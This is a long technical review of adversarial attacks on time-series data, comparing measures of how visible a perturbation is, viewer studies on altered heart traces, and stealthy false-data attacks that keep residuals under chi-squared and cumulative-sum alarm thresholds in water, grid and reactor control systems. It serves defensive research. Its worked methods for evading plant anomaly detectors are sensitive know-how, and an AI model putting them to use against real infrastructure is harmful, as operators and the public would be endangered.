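Researchers have proposed several other measures of how visible a change is, and a short example shows how much their results differ. Suppose a thermometer records 10, 11, 12, 13, 13, 12, 11 and 10 °C over eight hours, and an attacker may change each reading by up to 1 °C.

- **Step:** the attacker raises the first four readings by 1 °C and lowers the last four by 1 °C, giving 11, 12, 13, 14, 12, 11, 10 and 9.
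- **Zigzag:** the attacker alternately raises and lowers the readings by 1 °C, giving 11, 10, 13, 12, 14, 11, 12 and 9.

Both changes have the same L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms and alter the same number of readings. Someone who saw only the altered series would probably accept the step as an ordinary warm spell, while the zigzag reverses direction every hour. For every measure in the table except the standard deviation, a lower value should mean that the change is harder to notice.

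| Measure | Step | Zigzag | Better hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm (°C) | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Total of the jumps within the perturbation (°C) | 2 | 14 | Step |
| Share of the perturbation's energy at low frequencies | 82% | 3% | Zigzag |
| Dynamic time warping distance (°C) | 3 | 7 | Step |
| Wasserstein distance | 16 | 4 | Zigzag |
| Camouflage coefficient | 1.15 | 0.67 | Zigzag |
| Standard deviation of the altered series (originally 1.12 °C) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

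#### Smoothness

*Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack that avoids the sawtooth. The attack, as described in the 2023 version, minimises the perturbation's L2 norm and the total size of its jumps, Σ|δᵢ₊₁ − δᵢ|, while pushing the classifier's output away from its original prediction. In the table, the step has a total of 2 because it has one jump of 2 °C, and the zigzag has a total of 14 because it has seven such jumps.

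Chen and colleagues measure smoothness by the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of δ, which is 0.49 for the step and 3.92 for the zigzag. The variance is zero for any straight line, not only for a constant offset as they write, so a false warming of 1 °C every hour counts as perfectly smooth however long it lasts. The penalty used by Pialla and colleagues does count such a drift, but it is the same for a rise of 2 °C in one hour as for a rise of 2 °C over a whole day.

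Checking smoothness does not detect changes in level and trend, which can alter what the series means. To look for such changes in meaning, Pialla and colleagues gave each altered series the class of its most similar neighbour. In most datasets the class usually stayed the same, but in three all the altered series moved to a single class. They conclude that the true class had changed in those three. However, an attack can also fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it may have misclassified these series.

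#### High frequencies

Gu and colleagues recommend the opposite of smoothing. Their method, SFAttack, uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite the perturbation as a sum of slow and fast waves, removes the slowest quarter, and scales up the rest to restore the original L2 norm. The attack concentrates on a *shapelet*, a segment whose shape distinguishes one class from another, and gives the rest of the series a perturbation with a tenth of the L2 norm.

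The two approaches change different parts of the same pattern, a square wave. Its flat stretches are mostly low-frequency, and its sudden jumps contain high frequencies. Gu and colleagues remove the low frequencies and keep the oscillation because they think people notice the shifts in level. Pialla and colleagues think people notice the jumps, so they smooth them and keep the shifts.

SFAttack reduced the L2 norm by about 17.4% compared with earlier attacks and scored lower on dynamic time warping and low-frequency content. The low-frequency score is weak evidence of invisibility because the attack removes low frequencies by design. The L2 result is similarly weak because it matters only if a smaller norm makes a change less visible, which is the point in dispute. Gu and colleagues show example plots but report no test with viewers.

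The right choice may depend on the series. Fast oscillations could blend into a noisy vibration signal but would stand out on a smooth temperature curve. Neither a smoothness penalty nor a frequency limit on δ accounts for this, because both depend only on the perturbation and not on the original series.

#### Dynamic time warping

To find the dynamic time warping distance between series x and y, which is the total difference under the best pairing of their readings, a program fills in a table M, where

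M(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{M(i−1, j), M(i, j−1), M(i−1, j−1)}.

Each entry is the smallest total difference from matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of y. The three options in the minimum let the program move forward in one series, in the other or in both. The entry in the last corner is the distance between x and y.

The step's distance is only 3 because the altered series has almost the same rise and fall as the original, but about an hour earlier. After warping, the only mismatches are 1 °C each at the start, the peak and the end. The zigzag adds ups and downs that the original lacks, and warping cannot match them all.

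Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people ranked curves by similarity, and measures based on warping matched those rankings more closely than Euclidean distance did. But each iteration of the attack took about 12 seconds with a differentiable version of warping, compared with 0.05 seconds for their smoothness measure. At 300 iterations, altering a single trace with the warping measure would take about an hour. Their sample trace made with that measure also had suspicious spikes, so a measure that ranks ordinary curves well may not work well in an attack.

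Warping can give a delayed household peak a distance of zero, but an operator who knows when demand usually peaks would notice the delay.

#### Wasserstein distance

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) argue that L-infinity and similar norms are inappropriate for judging whether two time series look alike, and propose the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance treats each series as a row of piles of earth and measures the work needed to turn one row into the other, based on how much earth moves and how far. In *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, Wessell (2023) computes it by taking the running total of the differences between the two series and summing its absolute values.

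For the zigzag, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and gives a distance of 4, because each raised hour sits next to a lowered one and the earth moves only one hour. The step's running total climbs to 4 before returning to zero and gives a distance of 16. The measure therefore assigns a smaller distance to the more jagged series. Wessell notes that it is, strictly speaking, undefined when the original and perturbed series have different totals, so it does not properly apply to a thermometer that reads too high all day.

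#### Distance to the class

Wang, Du and colleagues ask whether an altered series still looks like a member of its original class. Their *camouflage coefficient* is

C = (‖x′ − m_a‖ / d_a) / (‖x′ − m_b‖ / d_b),

where x′ is the altered series, a is its original class and b is the wrong class that the model now predicts. The average series of a class is m, and d is the average distance of the class's members from m. A value below 1 means that the altered series is closer to its original class, after allowing for how spread out each class is.

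Suppose the original temperatures are the average of their class, and the wrong class contains days that warm up early, with an average of 12, 13, 13, 12, 12, 11, 10 and 9 °C. If both classes are equally spread out, the zigzag scores 0.67 and the step 1.15. The step looks like a natural early-warming day, and its score indicates that the model's new answer is reasonable. The zigzag looks like no day in either class but scores well because it is closer to the right class than to the wrong one. The coefficient therefore helps identify a change of meaning but can miss an obvious distortion.

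Wang, Du and colleagues say that an attack "somewhat fails" if the coefficient exceeds 1. Their attack, TSFool, had the lowest average of the ten attacks they compared, at 0.81, but it exceeded that threshold on one of the ten single-channel datasets, where it scored 1.13.

#### Matched statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa's TSA-STAT instead limits how far an attack may change statistical features of the series, such as its mean and standard deviation. This can rule out a large offset or a burst of extra variation that a norm bound would allow. But many such features do not depend on the order of the readings. The step and the zigzag produce the same eight temperatures in a different order, so they have the same mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and a limit on those features would allow both or neither. Features that compare neighbouring readings could distinguish them.

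### Tests with viewers

Most papers that claim their perturbations are invisible do not test this on people, and Wessell writes that very few papers have done so. Pialla and colleagues judged their plots themselves, Gu and colleagues relied on distance scores and examples, and Ding and colleagues used a detector. The studies that recruited viewers asked them different questions, and only one had them pick the altered series out of a pair.

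*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a network that sorts heart traces into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD produced square-wave patterns that no heart would produce, so Han and colleagues replaced each change with a weighted average of the changes around it. The smoothed attack made the network misclassify 74% of the traces it had classified correctly before.

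Two specialists then looked at pairs of traces, one original and one altered. They identified the altered trace in 95% of 100 pairs made with PGD and in 62% of 100 pairs made with the smoothed attack. Smoothing clearly made the changes harder to see, possibly without a smaller limit on each reading. A weighted average of changes between −ε and ε stays within that range, so if both sets of traces used the same ε, the attacks had the same L-infinity budget but very different visibility.

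Han and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the smoothed traces "cannot be distinguished" from the originals. The specialists scored 62% overall (65% for the heart-rhythm specialist and 59% for the other doctor), while guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they did not recognise the alteration, they recognised it in about 24% of pairs, compared with 90% for PGD.

Han and colleagues also asked whether the two traces in a pair showed the same condition. On average, the specialists said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs and no for the remaining 1.4%. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), a Medical Xpress article on the later journal version, reported that the clinicians found 1.4% of readings mislabelled. The low rate is evidence that the attack rarely changed the specialists' diagnosis, but not that the alteration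 was invisible, because a doctor can see a strange wobble and still recognise the rhythm.

Chen and colleagues showed 57 people recruited online an original heart trace with two altered versions and asked which version looked closer to the original. Each comparison between two measures used 600 originals, with five viewers for each, for 9,000 judgements in all. In 81.34% of cases, most viewers preferred the attack based on smoothness to the one based on the L2 norm. In 59.67% of cases, most preferred smoothness alone to a mixture of smoothness and the L2 norm, so adding a penalty on the norm made the traces look slightly less like the originals. These results support smoothness over L2 for heart traces, but they don't show that either change was invisible, since the better of two altered traces may still look wrong.

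Three cardiologists also classified 48 traces, 12 original and 36 altered. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. Some of the altered traces came from the L2 attack, whose sample plot has small repeated peaks that Chen and colleagues call almost impossible in a heart rhythm. The cardiologists based their diagnoses on the intervals between the main peaks and thought instrument noise might have caused the small disturbances. A change can therefore be visible without making anyone suspect an attack.

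Wang, Du and colleagues recruited 65 volunteers and asked seven questions in each of two studies of heart traces. In one study, volunteers chose whether an altered trace fitted better with its original class or with the wrong class that the model had predicted. The original class received 258 of 455 votes and the majority on five of the seven questions. In the other study, which compared *TSFool* with PGD, volunteers chose the *TSFool* trace as the better fit to the original class in 396 of 455 votes. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this result to the camouflage coefficient, but the size of the changes may also explain it. Across their ten single-channel datasets, PGD's perturbations averaged 22.7% of the data's range and *TSFool*'s averaged 4.6%. They did not ask volunteers in either study whether they could see an alteration.

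Wessell showed six medical professionals 206 altered heartbeats and 13 genuine ones, without the originals for comparison, and asked whether each was natural or computer-generated. They judged 40.0% of the L2 examples natural, 43.1% of the L-infinity examples and 45.8% of the Wasserstein examples. These differences were not statistically significant.

The readers also accepted only 51.3% of the genuine heartbeats, so the test provides little evidence about any of the methods. One reader explained that physicians rarely see a heartbeat by itself. Wessell recommends using longer traces in future studies and suggests showing the original beside the altered version.

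If viewers see the original trace alongside the perturbed one, the test measures whether they can detect any difference. Without the original, they can judge only whether the trace looks natural. Chen and colleagues describe a simple attack in which someone replaces a patient's trace with another person's. The perturbation could have a huge norm, yet the replacement would look entirely natural on its own. Comparing it with the patient's earlier recordings could expose it.

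All four groups used heart traces, which have a familiar shape and are read by trained people. Their results may not apply to electricity demand, where a sudden rise could come from an attack or from someone switching on a kettle. For some systems, nobody looks at the plot. Han and colleagues point out that clinicians could not practically read all the recordings that wearable devices produce. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a dishonest cardiologist alters traces to fool an insurer's checking software, so a visible zigzag would matter only if someone at the insurer opened the trace.

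## Plausibility checks and the damage that can pass them

Software may screen the incoming readings even if nobody looks at a plot. Like a norm bound, an automatic plausibility check defines a feasible set, which contains every perturbation that raises no alarm. An attacker who also has a perturbation budget must satisfy both limits.

The table lists common checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. A residual r is the difference between a reading and the value a model of the process predicted.

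| Check | A series passes if | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Every reading lies between a fixed minimum and maximum | Separate limits on each reading |
| Rate of change | No reading differs from the one before by more than a set amount | Limit on each step |
| Residual threshold | \|r\| ≤ τ at every step | L-infinity bound on the residuals |
| Chi-squared | rᵀΣ⁻¹r ≤ α at every step | Weighted L2 bound across sensors |
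| Cumulative sum | The total of \|r\| − b never exceeds τ over any stretch | Bound on the running total |
| Learned detector | The detector's anomaly score stays below a threshold | No simple formula |

### Range and rate of change

A range check catches gross faults but hardly restricts an attacker. If the check accepts readings from −40 to 60 °C and the true temperature is 21 °C, an attacker can raise the reading by 39 °C or lower it by 61 °C.

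A rate-of-change check restricts the pattern of the attack as well as its size. In the four-reading forecaster, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 °C does the most damage with a zigzag. Limiting how much δ can change between neighbouring readings gradually removes the zigzag:

| Largest change in δ between neighbours (°C) | Most damaging perturbation | Shift in the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
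| 1.0 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The first limit has no effect, because two changes within the budget can't differ by more than 1.0 °C. The last limit allows only a constant offset.

A real check has no access to δ, so it compares the altered readings. The true temperatures in the example are 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C. If the check allows changes of up to 2.0, 1.5 or 1.0 °C per hour, the largest upward shifts are again 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 °C. The largest downward shifts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 °C, because the natural warming leaves more room to lower a reading than to raise it. Under the 1.0 °C limit, the attacker can send 18.5, 19.5, 20.5 and 20.5 °C. That limit would also flag genuine readings from any morning that warmed slightly faster than this one.

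### Residuals against a process model

A process model predicts each reading from earlier readings, and sometimes also from the commands sent to valves and pumps. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides detection into this prediction and a statistical test on the residual, the difference between the predicted and observed readings. The survey calls a test *stateless* if it considers only the current residual and *stateful* if it also considers earlier ones.

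The simplest stateless test flags any residual larger than τ. This is an L-infinity bound, but it is centred on the prediction, which the attacker can influence. Suppose a model predicts that the water level in a tank will equal the last reported level plus the net inflow since then. An attacker who adds 1 cm to one reading also raises the next prediction by 1 cm, and can then add another 1 cm to the next reading. After 20 steps the reported level is 20 cm too high, although no residual has exceeded 1 cm.

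In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a slow attack of this kind on a chemical reactor. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and the residual check had raised no alarm. They propose a separate warning that estimates whether a hidden attack could take the process from its present condition to an unsafe state, and how close to that state it might already be. This warning doesn't depend on noticing anything odd in the readings.

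#### The chi-squared test

With several sensors, operators often use a chi-squared test, which flags a step if rᵀΣ⁻¹r exceeds a threshold α. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. Suppose two thermometers have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and a correlation of 0.8. For a false alarm rate of 1%, α is 9.21. If both residuals start at zero, an attacker can raise both readings by up to about 1.44 °C without being flagged, but can raise one and lower the other by only about 0.48 °C each. The test is stricter about changes in opposite directions because the two residuals usually rise and fall together.

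The attacker's freedom also depends on what the attacker can observe. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) consider an attacker who knows the process model but chooses the changes without seeing the current noise. This attacker can't avoid alarms entirely, so it tries to keep the alarm rate close to normal. Anand and colleagues prove that for a linear system this goal is equivalent to a weighted L2 budget, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ Δτ, where δ here is the change to the residual at one step.

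In their example of a mass on a spring with three sensors, a threshold of 12.838 gives a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and Δτ is 0.385. The attacker can therefore shift the residual by √0.385, or 0.62 standard deviations, which raises the alarm rate to about 0.9%.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) assumes a stronger attacker who sees every true reading and can cancel the noise. That attacker can hold the residual exactly at the threshold, which in the same example is √12.838, or 3.58 standard deviations. The paper calls this a *zero-alarm attack*. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends such attacks as a benchmark, because they show operators the worst damage an attacker could do without raising an alarm.

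An attack that triggers no alarms may still leave evidence. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, an operator should expect about ten alarms in 2,000 readings, so seeing none would be suspicious.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum test, usually shortened to CUSUM, adds up residuals that are individually too small to flag. After each reading it computes

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b)

and raises an alarm if S exceeds τ. The allowance b must be larger than the average |r| in normal operation, or the sum would keep growing without an attack.

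Suppose there is no noise and an attacker has 20 steps. A per-step threshold of 3 accepts a residual of 3 at every step, for a total of 60. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5 limits the total to 20 × 1 + 5 = 25. In the tank example, where each residual carries over into the next prediction, these totals are the final errors in the reported level.

The comparison isn't fair until both checks are set to the same false alarm rate, because any check can reduce the damage by raising more false alarms. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the per-step threshold of 3 would flag about one normal reading in 370. Lowering it to 1.25 would cut the total to 25 but flag 21% of normal readings.

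The cumulative sum can be more lenient than the per-step threshold. Starting from zero, it accepts a single residual of 6, twice the per-step limit. An operator worried about both sudden jumps and slow drift could run both checks, but together they would raise more false alarms than either alone.

After the attacker has used up the threshold, the residual can average only the allowance b per step. The threshold therefore determines the initial burst, and the allowance determines the damage in a long attack. Murguia and Ruths show this trade-off with a cumulative sum of the chi-squared statistic. They prove that an allowance larger than the number of sensors keeps the sum from drifting upwards in normal operation, and they choose the threshold to match the false alarm rate of an ordinary chi-squared test.

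For a single sensor and a false alarm rate of 1%, the ordinary test lets an attacker hold the residual at 2.58 standard deviations indefinitely without raising an alarm. The cumulative version, with an allowance of 1.5, limits the long-run residual to about 1.22 standard deviations. An allowance closer to 1 would restrict the attacker further, but a small error in the noise estimate could trigger repeated false alarms.

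### Order, sign and learned detectors

*When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026) distinguishes checks that use only the size of the residuals from checks that also use their order or sign. The threshold, chi-squared and cumulative sum tests described above use only size. If an attacker holds a residual at +2.5 for 20 steps, a threshold of 3 never flags it. But 20 independent residuals have about a one in 500,000 chance of all sharing the same sign, so a simple count of signs would expose the attack. Tests for correlation between successive residuals can also detect it.

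A learned detector can pick up such patterns without an engineer specifying them. It gives each stretch of readings an anomaly score, and its feasible set contains every perturbation that keeps the score below the alarm threshold. The set may have an irregular shape, so an attacker usually has to search for a perturbation that passes.

Anand and colleagues used TimesFM, Google's pretrained forecasting model, as a second check alongside a conventional chi-squared test. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from its recent history, and a chi-squared test then examines the prediction errors. On a simulated power network with 34 measurements, the conventional check raised no alarms during attacks designed to evade it, but the TimesFM check detected the attack in all ten trials.

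The attacker in those trials did not know about the second check. In a further test on the mass and spring with a single sensor, Anand and colleagues let the attacker query that check. An attack designed only against the conventional check had shifted the estimated state by 0.637, and the attack that tried to evade both checks shifted it by 0.007.

This 91-fold reduction may overstate the protection. Anand and colleagues describe their test of the adaptive attacker as preliminary. The search ran for only 20 iterations in each of ten trials, and a better search might have found more damaging attacks. Zhang and colleagues also showed that TimesFM itself can be attacked, and an attacker who can steer its prediction can make a false reading look normal.

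### Undetected damage against false alarms

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by running a fixed set of attacks and measuring how many it catches at each false alarm rate. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and their co-authors show why this can mislead. They built a simple linear model of the acidity in a water treatment plant and combined it with a cumulative sum test. This detector caught every attack they first tried, including one on a pump that a stateless test missed, but they had designed those attacks without considering the detector.

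Urbina and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows the process model, the test and the threshold, and who designs a new attack whenever the operator changes the threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they measure two other quantities:

- **Security:** the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in a quantity that matters, such as a tank's water level.
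- **Usability:** the expected time between false alarms, estimated by dividing the length of a recording without attacks by the number of alarms in it.

One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer this measure to the false alarm rate because how often a given rate produces false alarms depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector tests a reading every second, but only about every six weeks if it tests one every hour.

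Researchers compared detectors in three settings, because no single setting measures both false alarms and the damage from undetected attacks well. Data from a working plant give a realistic false alarm rate, but researchers can't attack the plant. A simulation allows any attack but has artificial noise. A physical testbed is a compromise, since researchers can attack it as long as they don't damage the equipment.

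#### The water treatment testbed

The first setting was a room-sized water treatment plant. Water with a pH below 5 would damage its filters and pipes. With the best of three process models, a nonlinear one, an attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low undetected. With the other two, a linear model and a simpler nonlinear one, the attacker needed less than three minutes. No model could prevent the damage if the attack lasted long enough, so a better model mainly gave operators more time.

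In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level below the true one. The tank would overflow if the reported level was 0.3 m below the true level when it reached the point at which the inlet closes. With a stateless test, the operator could prevent this only by setting thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. A cumulative sum test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

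Urbina and colleagues consider that number of alarms tolerable. It amounts to more than eight a day for one tank, which could overwhelm the staff of a plant with hundreds of similar checks. The estimate is also rough, because the eight-hour recording without attacks contained only about three false alarms at that setting.

#### A working water facility

The second setting used network recordings from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. Urbina and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could have altered the recorded signals without triggering an alarm. The cumulative sum test again allowed less deviation than the stateless one.

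They also improved the process model by predicting a signal from both its own past and that of a closely correlated signal. This reduced the largest undetected deviation, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. The pair they chose had a correlation of 0.9996, among the highest in the facility, so the reduction would probably be smaller for most other signals.

A physical law can link sensors in a similar way. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses the fact that people who enter an area must leave it or remain there. It defines the *attack margin* as the proportion by which this law reduces the worst undetected damage. Each additional pedestrian counter the attacker controls adds a way to change the data without detection. The law can rule out only a limited number of these ways, so its protection may weaken as the attacker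 controls more counters.

#### Simulated grid frequency

The third setting was a simulation of the control system that keeps a power grid near 60 Hz, and the attacker altered commands instead of readings. The frequency deviation was about ten times smaller with a model that used both commands and readings than with one that used past readings alone. The cumulative sum outperformed the stateless test except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds.

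The damage also depended on the controller. If the controller responded only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz. A controller that also responded to the accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back, but the temporary deviation could still be large. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators.

Attacks on readings had the same lasting effect under both controllers. They were also easier to hide than attacks on commands, because the attacker could calculate exactly which false reading would pass the plausibility check. An attacker who alters a command can't be sure what reading will follow, since customer demand also affects the frequency.

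The stateful test did better in all three settings, although most earlier papers had used stateless ones. The damage figures are only lower bounds because the attacks were greedy. They used the most harmful reading at each step, and a planned sequence might do more harm. The comparison also assumes that the attack affects the residuals. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model expects while driving the process to an unsafe state.

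### A small offset in a long record

A perturbation can be tiny compared with the noise and still be easy to detect if it lasts. Suppose the residuals are white noise, each independent of the others, and an attacker adds a constant 0.2 standard deviations to each. A two-sided threshold of three standard deviations then flags 0.32% of readings instead of 0.27%. The cumulative sum of absolute residuals also barely changes, because the average absolute residual rises only from 0.80 to 0.81.

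The average of the signed residuals reveals the offset much more clearly. Averaging n readings shrinks the noise by a factor of √n and leaves the offset unchanged. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a test that flags unusually high averages gives these results:

| Readings | Offset relative to the noise in the average | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 95% |

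An attack that stays within a budget of 0.2 standard deviations per reading can therefore still be detected. With hourly data, an operator would have a good chance of noticing this one within 17 days.

The test assumes that the operator knows the direction of the offset. If it could be positive or negative, the chance of detection after 400 readings falls slightly, to 92%. Correlated noise is a bigger problem. If each residual had a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, with the correlation fading steadily over longer gaps, 400 readings would carry about as much information about the average as 44 independent ones, and the chance of detection would fall to 16%.

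*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) presents a detector specifically for constant offsets that an attacker has chosen to be hard to notice. According to the paper, researchers have paid more attention to designing stealthy attacks than to accounting for stealth when designing detectors.

### Stealth against any detector

An attack that passes one check may fail another, so some researchers define stealth without reference to a particular detector. They ask how different the data under attack are, statistically, from normal data. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

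D(P‖Q) = the average of log(P/Q) over data drawn from P

P is the probability distribution of the data under attack, and Q is the distribution in normal operation. The divergence between them is zero if they are identical and grows as the data provide more evidence of an attack. For a constant offset of 0.2 standard deviations in white noise, the divergence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 per reading, which adds up to 0.5 over 25 readings and 8 over 400.

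#### The bound of Bai and colleagues

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses this measure to define two levels of stealth. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than in normal operation. It is *ε-stealthy*, a weaker condition, if no detector that keeps its chance of missing the attack below some fixed level can have a false alarm probability that shrinks faster than about e^(−εk) as the number of readings k grows. Here ε measures how detectable the attack is, not the size of a perturbation.

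An attack can be ε-stealthy only if its long-run divergence per reading is at most ε. This divergence can come from residuals that have an unusual distribution at each step or from residuals that become correlated over time. A detector can therefore catch a perturbation through these correlations even if every individual residual looks ordinary.

Their main result limits the damage. They consider an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a linear process with Gaussian noise, where the controller estimates the state of the process with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy readings. For a process with N sensors,

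error under attack ≤ normal error + N·(g(ε/N) − 1), where g(x) is the larger solution of g = 2x + 1 + ln g.

The errors are mean squared errors in the predicted readings, scaled by the normal variance of the residuals. With one sensor, the bound gives:

| ε | Largest increase in error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

For small ε, the increase is roughly 2√ε. To halve the possible damage, an operator would have to make attacks about four times as detectable, for example by reducing ε from 0.0004 to 0.0001.

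For some systems, Bai and colleagues construct an attack that reaches the bound. It leaves the residuals random and uncorrelated but increases their variance. At ε = 0.02, the variance rises by 31%, whereas a constant offset with the same divergence would add only 4% to the mean squared residual. Random errors are much harder to detect than a steady push that adds the same squared error. But an attacker who wants a tank to overflow needs to push its level up, and a larger mean squared error may not do that.

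The definition also describes very long records. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses divergence because the error rates of the best possible test are usually hard to calculate. But it warns that divergence may be a poor measure of stealth when the record is short.

#### Undetectable attacks that still do harm

According to the bound, a strictly stealthy attack can't increase the error at all. This result depends on Bai and colleagues' setting, where the attacker alters only commands and damage is measured as the error in the Kalman filter's estimate. In that setting, any increase in the error also shows up in the residuals. An attacker who replaces the readings with false but normal-looking ones can hide the true state, so the error can grow without showing up in the residuals.

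Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) study attacks of this kind on software agents in *Illusory Attacks*. They limit the divergence between the whole sequences of observations an agent would receive with and without an attack. A norm limit on each observation would allow a sequence whose values look normal individually but change in a physically impossible way. A limit on whole sequences also covers these cases.

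In a simple example with two starting states, Franzmeyer and colleagues show that an attack with zero divergence can cut the agent's expected reward from 1 to 1/6. The agent sees each state as often as usual, but many of its observations are wrong. In larger simulations, a learned detector caught attacks from earlier work almost every time and the divergence-limited ones rarely. Ten volunteers watched videos of two of these simulations and judged the divergence-limited attacks suspicious about as often as normal behaviour. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

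Divergence values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Bai and colleagues average over attacked data, while Franzmeyer and colleagues average over normal data. For a 31% increase in variance, the first method gives 0.020 and the second gives 0.017.

Normal operation may also cover a range of conditions. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which studies attacks on systems that share encryption keys using pulses of light, measures the divergence between the attacked data and the closest match that normal operation could produce. It uses this divergence to bound how quickly any monitor can detect an attack for a given average time between false alarms.

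When readings are independent and false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay in detecting a known change is roughly ln(γ)/D readings, where γ is the average number of readings between false alarms and D is the divergence between the attacked data and the closest explanation without an attack. With an offset of 0.2 standard deviations and one false alarm every 10,000 readings, the delay would be about 460 readings. But if an untampered thermometer could have the same constant error, D would be zero, and no test of those readings could distinguish the attack from poor calibration, however long the record. The operator would need other evidence, such as readings from a second thermometer that the attacker can't alter.

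## Measured damage and detection as the budget grows

To judge how large an attack an operator should worry about, researchers need to measure, at each budget, how much damage the attack does and how often a check catches it. Most experiments on time series measure only the damage, and those that measure both seldom vary the budget.

### Six pretrained forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked six large pretrained forecasting models on eight datasets, including solar power, road traffic, retail sales and births. They tested 16 budgets, each combining a limit on the size of the changes (ε of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) with a limit on the share of readings the attacker could alter (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%).

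The main measure is the relative increase in forecast error, so 0.5 means the error rose by half and 1 means it doubled. Each result is an average over the 16 budgets. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight datasets.

| Model | PGD | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
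| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, so PGD has no usable gradient to follow.

TimesFM's clean error on the solar data was 36% of the average output, so a 49-fold increase implies a typical error of about 18 times the average output. A solar plant's peak is usually only a few times its average, so an operator could reject most such forecasts without looking at the input. For this model, even the smallest ε may have been too large to show where the damage begins to matter.

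UniTS had the smallest increase in error under SimBA on every dataset, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. But PGD raised its error on the sales data by 146%, more than it raised Moirai's. The negative result for UniTS on the births data means the attack made the forecasts slightly more accurate, which can happen when an attack uses the clean forecast as its reference.

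An average over 16 budgets doesn't show how the error changes with the budget. An average relative increase of 1 could mean that the error doubled at every budget, or that it stayed the same at 15 of them and rose to 17 times its original value at the last. Zhang and colleagues therefore also plotted error against budget. In untargeted attacks, the error kept growing as ε or the share of altered readings increased.

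The curves show absolute error, which can give a different impression from the relative increases. Moirai's average relative increase was 39% on both the births data and a dataset from web operations, yet Zhang and colleagues describe it as stable under SimBA on the first and much worse on the second. Its clean error was 0.03 on the births data and 1.19 on the web data, so the same percentage adds about 0.01 to the births error and 0.46 to the web error. A paper should report both measures, since relative error makes accurate models look fragile and absolute error does the same to hard datasets.

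In targeted attacks, the effect levelled off above some budget, partly because of how it was measured. The measure is the share of the original distance to the target that the attack removes, which can't exceed 1, whereas an untargeted attack can increase the error without limit. Against TimesFM, PGD removed 58% of the distance when the target was the forecast turned upside down and 80% when it was a steady drift.

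When the target differed from the clean forecast only in its last quarter, UniTS's forecasts under PGD were about seven times as far from the target as its clean forecasts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers find it harder to change one part of a forecast than its overall shape. They may be right, but an unperturbed input would score zero, so a large negative score is another sign that the search failed.

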